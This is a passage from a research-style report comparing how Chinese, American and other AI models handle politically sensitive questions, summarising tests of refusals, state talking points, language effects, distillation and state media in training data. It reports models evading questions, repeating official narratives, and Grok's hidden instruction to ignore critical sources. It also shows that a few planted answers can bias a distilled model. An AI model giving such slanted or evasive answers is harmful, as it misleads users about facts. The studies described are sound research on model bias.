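Keeping both options open can be difficult. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. Her office withdrew the statement a day later without fully explaining why. American officials were then warning companies against using Huawei's AI chips, so it is reasonable to guess that Washington applied pressure. However, the chips may have been a bigger problem than the models.

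Access to rival suppliers also helps importing countries politically, because people can compare models that leave out different facts and governments can threaten to switch if one supplier's terms get worse. Both benefits depend on exporters continuing to share their models, so American limits on foreign users and Chinese limits on releasing new weights would hurt importers even if each government only meant to protect its own security.

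India has tried to block some uses of foreign models while allowing others. In early 2025, its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because confidential documents might leak. At about the same time, the technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Local hosting would keep users' data in the country, but it would not change how the models answer questions about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims.

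## Tests of whether exported models repeat state positions

A model built to satisfy a government can refuse a sensitive question, give a false or incomplete answer, or repeat the official position. Researchers have measured how often models do each of these, mostly in Chinese models. The rates they report range from under 1% to nearly 100%, largely because they asked different questions and accessed the models in different ways.

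### Refusals and wrong answers

Pan and Xu usually asked a model each of their 145 questions 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule matched human judgment in over 90% of cases.

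Length and accuracy separate the two groups less clearly. The Chinese models' answers were shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals. But in the supplementary figures, DeepSeek's remaining answers were about as long as GPT-4's, at roughly 400 characters, and much of the gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000. DeepSeek was completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within that range at 8%, although BaiChuan's figure may be low partly because it seldom answered.

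Some of the wrong answers were evasions. Asked about internet censorship in China, one model wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully, but did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another disputed that the dissident Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, on the grounds that no official information in China described him as one.

To check whether weaker models or different customers could explain the Chinese models' higher refusal rates, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Deng Xiaoping, China's charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these, which is hard to explain if the models were just weak or cautious in general. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before China's rules took effect in August 2023. That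 fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM came out of a university, which could also explain its openness. Pan and Xu do not claim to have settled the cause. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what users encounter today.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a tighter experiment on ten models, changing only where a political request was set. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or invented country. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research had found the same priority among censors of Chinese social media, who left up a good deal of criticism but removed posts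 that could prompt people to organise.

General caution cannot explain why changing the country would change the reply. But the overall gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models Liu and colleagues compared, so a single refusal rate for "Chinese AI" is not very informative.

### Official positions in ordinary answers

An answer that repeats a government's position can be harder for a user to notice than a refusal, because it may look like any other answer. To count such answers, someone has to decide what the government's position is.

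CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading as the American models did. This ratio does not show how common such answers were.

CAISI's later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking gives percentages. For each question, CAISI's staff had a list of party talking points, and they measured how many of them the model's answer agreed with. The "CCP alignment score" is the average:

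score = average over all questions of (talking points the answer agrees with / talking points on the list)

If a list has ten talking points and an answer agrees with two, that answer scores 20%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. The model could have scored 26% by repeating every talking point in about a quarter of its answers, or about a quarter of the points in every answer, so the score is not the share of answers that were propaganda. CAISI had added questions since September, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

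CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese products. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff also chose the questions and decided which claims were misleading. Academic researchers using their own questions have also found Chinese models repeating official positions, which supports the general finding, but the exact ratio still depends on CAISI's choices.

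CEIAS tested whether party positions appear when the question is about another country. In April 2026, its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions, on subjects from food to political opposition, about 36 countries and Taiwan. Anthropic's model Claude scored the answers from 0 to 3. A 2 meant material about China had displaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant the answer barely dealt with the country in question.

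The headline rates of 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin are the shares of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten worst topics, so they overstate the risk for an ordinary question. Across all 40 topics in English, excluding questions about Taiwan, 551 of 5,760 answers (just under 10%) scored 2 or 3. Questions about food, geography and history usually got normal answers.

Failure rates also varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5 failed 69% of the time when asked how a country treats political opposition, while DeepSeek V3.2 failed 19% of the time. All four models did badly when asked about each country's policy towards Taiwan, and Qwen 3.5 did worst, failing 86% of the time. That question accounted for more than half of Qwen's failures, since its overall failure rate across the ten topics was only about 14%. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable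 part of China.

CEIAS found that the topic triggered these answers and that a country's relations with China made little difference. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that the country mattered. But they counted refusals of requests for help, while CEIAS counted official statements in answers to factual questions. A model could help with a protest march in Kenya and still use the language of the Chinese foreign ministry when asked about Kenya's human rights record.

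CEIAS took the idea from Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which had tested DeepSeek on subjects related to Estonian security. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that when the service asked about the killings of civilians at Bucha in Ukraine, DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

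The CEIAS percentages are approximate, since no independent panel of people checked Claude's scoring. The scale also ignored whether the facts were right.

### Conflicting results for Kimi

CAISI's figures show Kimi nearly free of party positions in English, at 7%. This is compatible with CEIAS's finding that party material dominated 41% of Kimi's English answers on the ten worst topics.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, while CEIAS tested Kimi K2.5, from 2026. Their scales also differ. If 41% of a model's answers turned into official statements, and each of these agreed with a fifth of the talking points on CAISI's list, the model would score about 8% on CAISI's scale, almost the same as Kimi K2 Thinking did. CEIAS also reports only its ten worst topics, while CAISI averages over all its questions.

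How testers access a model may also affect the results. CEIAS used OpenRouter, so its results may reflect instructions added by a host. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warns that the developer's service might give different results. If CAISI tested Kimi the same way, Kimi's score reflects the weights alone.

A third test is harder to reconcile with CAISI's low English score. In a study for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, the China Media Project, a group that researches Chinese media, also examined Kimi K2 Thinking. The model ran on Hugging Face without web access and closely followed Chinese government narratives on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The group asked each question three times and judged the answers by reading them, so it produced no rate to compare with CAISI's 7%. It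 also chose subjects on which Beijing is least flexible, and an average over many subjects would hide how closely the model follows state positions on these few.

### Differences between languages

The table compares results in English and Chinese from three tests. The last five rows come from Ablove and colleagues, who tested chat services with 80 sensitive questions. Their Chinese figures are for simplified characters, the script used in mainland China.

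| Measure | Model or service | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party talking points in the answer | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | 26% |
| Answers that party material took over, ten worst topics | Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| | GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| | Qwen 3.5 | 14% | 14% |
| Questions the service blocked at least once in five trials | Baidu | 74% | 76% |
| | Kimi | 46% | 49% |
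| | DeepSeek | 35% | 38% |
| | Qwen | 20% | 30% |
| | Doubao | 4% | 6% |

The language used in testing strongly affects what most of the models write but has little effect on what most of the services block. GLM-5, for example, would look almost harmless if tested only in English. One likely reason for the difference is that a company can easily list forbidden words in several languages, whereas a model learns its political tendencies from examples, many of them in Chinese.

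This could also explain a puzzling result. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The replies in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. These were finished chatbots, and their filters probably hid some of the differences between languages. But many of the replies were official statements rather than refusals, so filters are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

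Models sometimes block questions or defend Chinese policy more in English than in other languages. Qwen's service blocked two questions about disputed territory when they were asked in English, but usually answered them in Chinese. The China Media Project found that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models aggressively defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when asked in Thai and Hindi.

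### What a company gets when it downloads the model

A downloaded model comes without the developer's filters, but *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) measured how much political training can remain in the weights.

The test set contains 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek R1 refused or met with a stock official statement, and that three American models treated as harmless. R1's failure rate in English is therefore 100% by design. On translations of the same questions, R1 failed 99.6% of the time in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The effect of its political training was weaker in Korean and Farsi but still present.

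About 97% of the English failures were official statements, and 3% were refusals. China's limit on refusals gives developers a reason to train models to give official statements instead. A company that checked R1 by counting refusals would have missed almost all of these failures. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found both refusals, which it calls "hard" censorship, and evasive answers, which it calls "soft" censorship.

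R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these questions it went straight to the statement, which suggests that it had learned a fixed response to certain subjects in training. Naseh and colleagues then gave the same questions to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, through Microsoft's cloud, and it failed on 13% of them. They had chosen questions that R1 had failed, so almost any other model would look better, but the gap still shows how much two models from one developer can differ.

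The political training can affect technical work too. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. When the request included a politically sensitive detail, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, the likelihood of severe flaws rose by up to half. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it could be a side effect of training the model to treat such words as dangerous.

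A company that uses the developer's own service also gets the developer's filters. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) gives an idea of how much these filters affect ordinary business. Eight Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 attempts to answer finance questions, or 0.08%, and no other model refused any. Fifteen of the 18 refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. A bank that covers Chinese state companies would run into refusals repeatedly, though one that analyses European companies might never notice them. The refusals also depended on how the models were accessed, because an intermediary can hide a filter that the developer's own service applies.

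Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, can produce a model with little of the original's political slant. The six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released failed on at most 0.3% of the R1dacted questions. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a similar result from CTGT, an American AI company. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model that CTGT distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in such camps. CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts.

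Whether a distilled model repeats state positions depends on its training examples. Naseh and colleagues distilled a model on 1,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the process with 30 of R1's official answers about Taiwan added. The second model failed on 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science stayed about the same. A model distilled from a Chinese one for accounting or coding will probably inherit little of its politics, but it may inherit a lot if a few political answers slip into the examples, and the usual tests of ability would not reveal this.

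### Russian, Gulf, Indian and American models

Most of these tests would miss political alignment in American models. Naseh and colleagues removed every question that one of their three American models classified as unsafe, and Pan and Xu asked only about China. An American model could evade questions about subjects that are sensitive in the United States and still appear open in both studies.

In a broader comparison, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models of every origin refused questions or omitted information, mostly in ways tailored to the developer's home audience. This would limit the effect of exports, because foreign users ask less often about the politicians these refusals and omissions protect.

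The China Media Project found examples from two other countries. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5 gave the facts in English about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and stressed the government's denials. Models that Indian companies had built on DeepSeek in early 2025 refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. These single cases show that downloaded weights can acquire a second set of political restrictions in their new country, but they do not show whether a government asked for the restrictions or a company added them out of caution.

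In the United States, the clearest cases involve the politics of a company's owner. In February 2025, users found a line in the hidden instructions for xAI's Grok 3 directing it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. In July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians, and xAI changed the instructions again. A company can correct hidden instructions more easily than weights, but it can also change them overnight without telling its customers.

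A state can also reach users without a successful chatbot of its own if chatbots it doesn't control pick up material from sources linked to it. The China Media Project cites a think tank's finding that four popular chatbots included material from sources linked to the Russian state in a fifth of their answers about Ukraine.

### Whether foreign users get a milder version

Moonshot's Kimi is the best evidence that a Chinese company treats foreign users differently. The downloaded version of Kimi K2 Thinking followed official narratives, but Moonshot's international website gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and cited Human Rights Watch and the US Department of Homeland Security. The China Media Project thinks this is probably because the website can search the web and draw on foreign sources, while the downloaded model has only its training. The website also began to answer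 other questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan from foreign sources, but then replaced the text with a refusal. When asked six times for programmes to preserve Uyghur culture, it always listed a study tour run by universities in Hong Kong and mainland China first.

A few months earlier, in February 2025, Ablove and colleagues tried the five services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found no such concession. The blocking worked the same way in all three places. For Kimi and Baidu they used sites on Chinese domains, so these results do not rule out a milder international site.

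Foreigners often get milder answers than mainland users, but mainly because they write in other languages or use a version that can search the web. There is little sign so far that developers train separate weights for export. They seem to have little reason to, since most programmers don't ask about subjects like Xinjiang and training a separate model would cost far more than adding web search. At Moonshot, programmers who download the model get stricter answers than people who use the website, which is the opposite of what a foreign customer might expect.

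### Whether newer models are stricter

Alibaba's models became stricter from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. The China Media Project found that Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, although it followed the party line on Tibet. A larger Qwen3 model, released in 2025, refused to answer questions that Qwen2.5 had answered.

DeepSeek's record is less consistent. CAISI describes R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, above both the original R1 from January and V3.1 from August. According to Albergotti, DeepSeek V4 Flash was still refusing sensitive questions or giving answers that favoured the government by the summer of 2026. CNAS's claim that Chinese models move closer to the party with each release therefore fits Qwen better than DeepSeek.

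Comparing results across studies cannot show whether a developer has tightened controls on its models. In 2023, Zhipu's ChatGLM refused 10% of Pan and Xu's questions. In 2026, party material dominated 62% of the Mandarin answers that its successor, GLM-5, gave on the topics with the worst results in CEIAS's test. Zhipu may have tightened its controls in between, but the two tests used different questions, and the CEIAS figure does not measure refusals.

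CAISI could repeat its existing set of questions, but its recent reports have concentrated on capability and security. CAISI (2026) published no alignment score for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and its July assessment of GLM-5.2 has none either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. Kimi K3 would be a good model with which to resume the alignment tests, because its predecessor matched CAISI's record score in Chinese.

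## Surveys of model values across countries and developers

Only a small part of what people ask AI models is about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. Models also express values when they answer questions about whether divorce is acceptable or how strictly to raise a child, and few governments tell developers how models should answer these questions. Researchers often compare models on such everyday matters by giving them questionnaires written for people.

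### How answers become a position on a map

The usual choice is the World Values Survey, which Maystre and colleagues used to measure the distance between countries' values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel turned its results into a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize personal freedom.

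*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten measures behind the map. Eight are single questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are short indexes, one of political priorities and one of whether children should learn independence or obedience and faith.

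Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, took the average answers of 88 countries and put them on a common scale, so that a question with ten possible answers did not count for more than one with two. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of answers that best separate the countries. The two most informative sums give the coordinates:

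x = 1.81 × first sum + 0.38 (higher means more self-expression)

y = 1.61 × second sum − 0.01 (higher means more secular)

A model answers the same ten items, and the same formulas place it on the map as if it were a country. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of their twelve models, and all ten were in the self-expressive half, including the four from China. OpenAI's GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), and Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, was at (3.28, 0.53). GPT-4o was therefore about half a unit from Yi-6B but three units from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

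### How far to trust the positions

A model's position depends partly on how researchers word the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote 30 versions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. A change of tone moved one of Mistral's models by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved one Qwen model by only 0.1. To see how often such instability drowns out real differences, they calculated a ratio for each model and question:

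noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

A value above 1 means that a single model's answers vary more than the models differ from one another. This was true in 49 of 117 cases, and GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. The test is deliberately strict because it adds the two kinds of noise together, and a more lenient formula would pass more cases. Still, a half-unit gap between two models means little. The finding that models cluster in the self-expressive half is better supported, because it recurs across many models and studies.

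Questionnaires also require models to choose, even when they would normally set out both sides. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by having models pick between two at a time, thousands of times. Models that refuse can drop out of the results. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place Llama 3.1 8B, because it refused to rate homosexuality or abortion. They also could not place AceGPT, the only model in their study built for Arabic speakers, because it declined to answer the question on national pride.

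Some survey questions, such as those about national pride, make little sense for a model because it has no country. Nguyen and Ahmad told the model that it was a human being, often an average or typical one. Its answers may therefore be estimates of what people think, which may differ from the values it expresses when it helps someone write a speech.

### Neighbours from different countries

The Economist gave the survey to 25 leading models for an article published on 25 June 2026. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post describing the article's map, most models were in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map, further out than the Western democracies in that quarter. The exception was xAI's Grok, which was high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly every country.

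A developer's country was a poor predictor of which models were neighbours on The Economist's map. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026) describes GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 as near-twins, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash as neighbours. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis. Tunguz, an investor, attributes the similarity between GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 to shared training data and the gap between the two DeepSeek models to different post-training, but the map provides no way to test either explanation. The wording of the questions may also account for some of the gap.

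In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models from China and the United States answer like people from their own countries. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire on moral principles and 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are justifiable. They compared each model's pattern of answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

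All the models that could be compared answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the 19 items, their similarity to Chinese people was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese developers. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, also made little difference. The main comparison on these items excludes five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, because they always refused to answer some of the items.

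"American" is a loose label for these values, because Haslett and colleagues compared only two nationalities. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a study by the Toronto company Transformer Lab in which leading models often matched Canadian opinion better than American opinion. The Economist also tested models on questions from a survey of American voters and found most of the models well to the left of the average voter. The models' values may resemble those of liberal, educated people in several rich countries more than those of any one nation.

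### Language and origin

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, compared GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on 260 World Values Survey items. Han and Liu asked each question 300 times in English, in simplified Chinese and in traditional Chinese (the script used in Taiwan). The repetition let them compare the full spread of answers as well as the average.

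Han and Liu used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and, on a common version of the scale, 1 when they don't overlap at all. If a model agrees with a statement 90% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, the divergence is about 0.05. If the Chinese figure is 10% instead, the divergence is about 0.53. For most questions the divergence was near zero, but for a minority the answers differed a lot between English and Chinese. When Han and Liu mapped all the answers together, they grouped more by language than by model. When an American and a Chinese model both answered in Chinese, their answers were closer to each other than to either model's answers in English.

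Haslett and colleagues found that language mattered little, but they measured whether a model came to resemble Chinese people, while Han and Liu measured whether its answers changed at all. Both findings can be true, because a model can answer differently in Chinese without moving much closer to Chinese opinion. Han and Liu also found that the models' positions differed from those of human respondents in every language. A Russian study that included GigaChat and YandexGPT also found that language mattered, affecting answers more than the choice of model did, according to Герцен (2026), in *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*.

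*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and suggests that a model's origin matters more. The researchers avoided questionnaires because most real use doesn't involve direct questions about opinions. In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then judged how positive its description was about the person. Tags such as "European Union" or "free market" linked each figure to political causes, so the team could see which causes each model tended to favour.

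The models' answers differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 55% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and those from the Gulf models Jais and Silma were at the conservative end. Language and the developer's region both affected the answers, and their effects were additive. Answers from American models in English were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than answers from Chinese models in Chinese. The Chinese models' answers were more positive about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

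Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Gemini was the most favourable to progressive causes and Grok the least. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe, while Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia. The title's claim that models reflect their creators slightly overstates the evidence, because Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences.

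On the most sensitive political subjects, such as those in Pan and Xu's questions, the developer's country matters far more than it does in value surveys. Both results can hold because they concern different subjects. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and the gap between their answers to each question is scored from 0 (the same) to 1 (opposite). If the gap is 0.05 on 95 ordinary questions and 0.9 on five about Chinese politics, the average is only 0.09. The models would look nearly identical in a value survey and nearly opposite in a censorship test made up of the five political questions.

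The surveys also leave out many of the questions most likely to divide the models. Haslett and colleagues compared the models' answers with Chinese people's, so they left out some questions on security and political regimes for which the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers. When Han and Liu surveyed the models in simplified Chinese, they left out the sensitive questions that interviewers had skipped in mainland China. When The Economist asked about Taiwan's independence, DeepSeek disagreed strongly and the models' answers were spread out.

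### Six chatbots and the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén et al., 2026) used Sweden's September 2026 election to test six AI models on politics outside the United States and China. The models wrote essays, speeches, social media captions and other texts in Swedish about 107 proposals, most of them from popular voter guides. Each proposal appeared in 77 kinds of writing task, and another AI model rated the texts from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely in favour).

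| Model | Developer's country | Average correlation with the other five | Proposals on which at least half the texts were balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | US | 0.82 | 43 |
| Claude | US | 0.82 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.81 | 11 |
| Mistral | France | 0.79 | 22 |
| GPT | US | 0.77 | 77 |
| Grok | US | 0.63 | 9 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that two models ranked the proposals in the same order, from most to least supported. DeepSeek's ranking was similar to those of Claude, Gemini and Mistral, while that of Grok, an American model, stood out. Grok's average score for requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants was +1.2, while the other models averaged about zero. GPT's ranking was fairly ordinary, but it wrote balanced texts far more often than the others. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though the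 differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable.

These positions are weaker than political convictions. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals have opposing aims. Some of this support probably reflects a tendency to agree with whatever proposal the user names. When the instructions said that a proposal was a good or a bad idea, every model argued for the requested side at least 83% of the time on average. Bruinsma and colleagues reported their results before human checks of the AI ratings were complete.

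### Why models resemble one another

Developers train their models on much of the same text. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many of them use, is 46% English, according to Tunguz. A Chinese developer that wants a capable model has good reason to include this text, along with the opinions in it. Talkie, a model in The Economist's tests that was trained only on writing from before 1931, is an extreme example of the effect of training text. Its answers rated God as extremely important and described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain".

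Distillation could carry values more directly from one developer to another. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), which describes a tool for giving models psychological tests, asks whether one company's values would pass into a rival's system in this way. They plausibly could if the copied answers touched on politics or morals. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, a few official answers about Taiwan were enough to change a distilled model. Even developers who don't intend to copy anyone train on pages that other companies' chatbots helped to write.

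Post-training has a less certain effect. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that it made each model's values more uniform but moved different models in different directions. Many developers reward helpful, polite and harmless answers, which would make models sound alike even if the companies never copied one another, but this shared method can still produce different values if companies choose different examples or raters.

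Common benchmarks give developers the same targets. Most benchmarks test skills such as coding, but public rankings based on users' votes also reward answers that a largely international audience likes. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba's wish to beat Western models on international leaderboards may explain Qwen's outlook. This is a guess, but it fits the theory that a company selling to a varied audience has reason to avoid favoring one nation's politics.

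Of these influences, only benchmarks clearly involve companies competing for approval. Training on shared text would make models similar even if each company had a monopoly in its home country. Competition may still contribute indirectly, because free text and distillation are cheap ways to catch up with a rival. We therefore cannot infer from a survey that finds similar values how much of the similarity competition caused.

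### Chinese state media in other countries' models

Shared web text also lets a government influence models it does not regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this influence in China's case in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages that also appeared in those articles.

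About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still take in most of the material.

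Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in commercial models. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, while a version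 trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China is a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese.

Commercial models show the pattern this experiment would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after translation into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time, but saw no difference on questions not about China. Results were similar when an AI model judged answers to real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party. Across 37 other countries, each with a language largely exclusive to it, GPT and Claude models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language where the press was less free.

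Together, the six studies by Waight and colleagues make a strong case that a state's media can affect a foreign model without anyone abroad choosing a Chinese product, though no single study proves that state media shaped ChatGPT or Claude. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and the training experiment added documents to a small finished model rather than training a large one from the start. The main tests used models no newer than GPT-4o, although Waight and colleagues report that they repeated three of the studies with the newest models at publication.

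This influence can increase both convergence and fragmentation. It brings American models' answers closer to those of Chinese models when people ask about China in Chinese, but widens the gap between an American model's Chinese and English answers. A Malaysian who writes to ChatGPT in Chinese may get a more favourable account of the Communist Party than a neighbour who writes in English. Developers could hide the difference by translating every question into English first, but the state's text would still be in the training data.

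### Snapshots, not trends

To show that models are converging, researchers need to ask the same questions at least twice, as in the surveys Maystre and colleagues compared, which were about ten years apart. The Economist, Haslett and colleagues, Han and Liu, Buyl and colleagues, and the Swedish team each compared models in a single round of testing. Their results show that models from different countries are often similar, but not whether those models were less similar in the past.

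Two studies follow models over time, but neither measures how much values differ between developers' models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* traces the GPT, Qwen and Llama families over several releases and finds that the values of successive GPT models "converge" into a more compact core. This convergence is among one company's models, which could become more consistent with each other while moving away from a competitor's. Early models such as GPT-2 also had trouble answering questions coherently, so some of the change may reflect greater ability.

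*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. It tracks how far each model's answers are from a reference text, but warns that the sizes of these distances are not meaningful enough to compare between series. The study can therefore show that a model changed during the campaign, but not that two models moved closer together.

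Even comparisons with people mix different periods, since the latest round of the World Values Survey that Han and Liu used ran from 2017 to 2022. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daepp, 2026) found that four leading models, when portraying 40 countries, tended to place them several years behind their latest surveyed positions. That study is about how models describe other people's values, but it suggests that a model's description of a society can be out of date even if it was once accurate.

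Researchers could partly fill the gap now. Old versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral are still available to download, so a team could ask every release the same questions in several wordings and languages, then check whether the average difference between developers' models' answers has shrunk by more than the noise. Closed models are harder to test this way because companies withdraw old versions, and the recorded answers come from studies that asked different questions.

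## How models are adapted for local markets

Models that give similar answers in surveys can diverge when someone adapts them for a particular country. Adapting a model can be as simple as telling it to answer in Estonian or as demanding as training a new one from scratch. Most developers who adapt a model want it to have a better command of the local language and more local knowledge, and they can achieve both without changing its politics.

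### Five methods, from cheapest to dearest

| Method | What the local developer does | Effect on political answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes a system prompt that sets the language, tone and role | Can shift opinions at once, but leaves the weights as they were |
| Retrieval | Has the service search local documents and add relevant passages to the question | Can supply missing facts on subjects the documents cover |
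| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on thousands of example answers | Can change positions and remove refusals if some examples are political |
| Continued training | Trains the model on billions of words of local text, usually before fine-tuning | Mostly improves language, with unpredictable political effects |
| Training from nothing | Chooses all the text and all the example answers | Gives the most control, although web text still carries other people's views |

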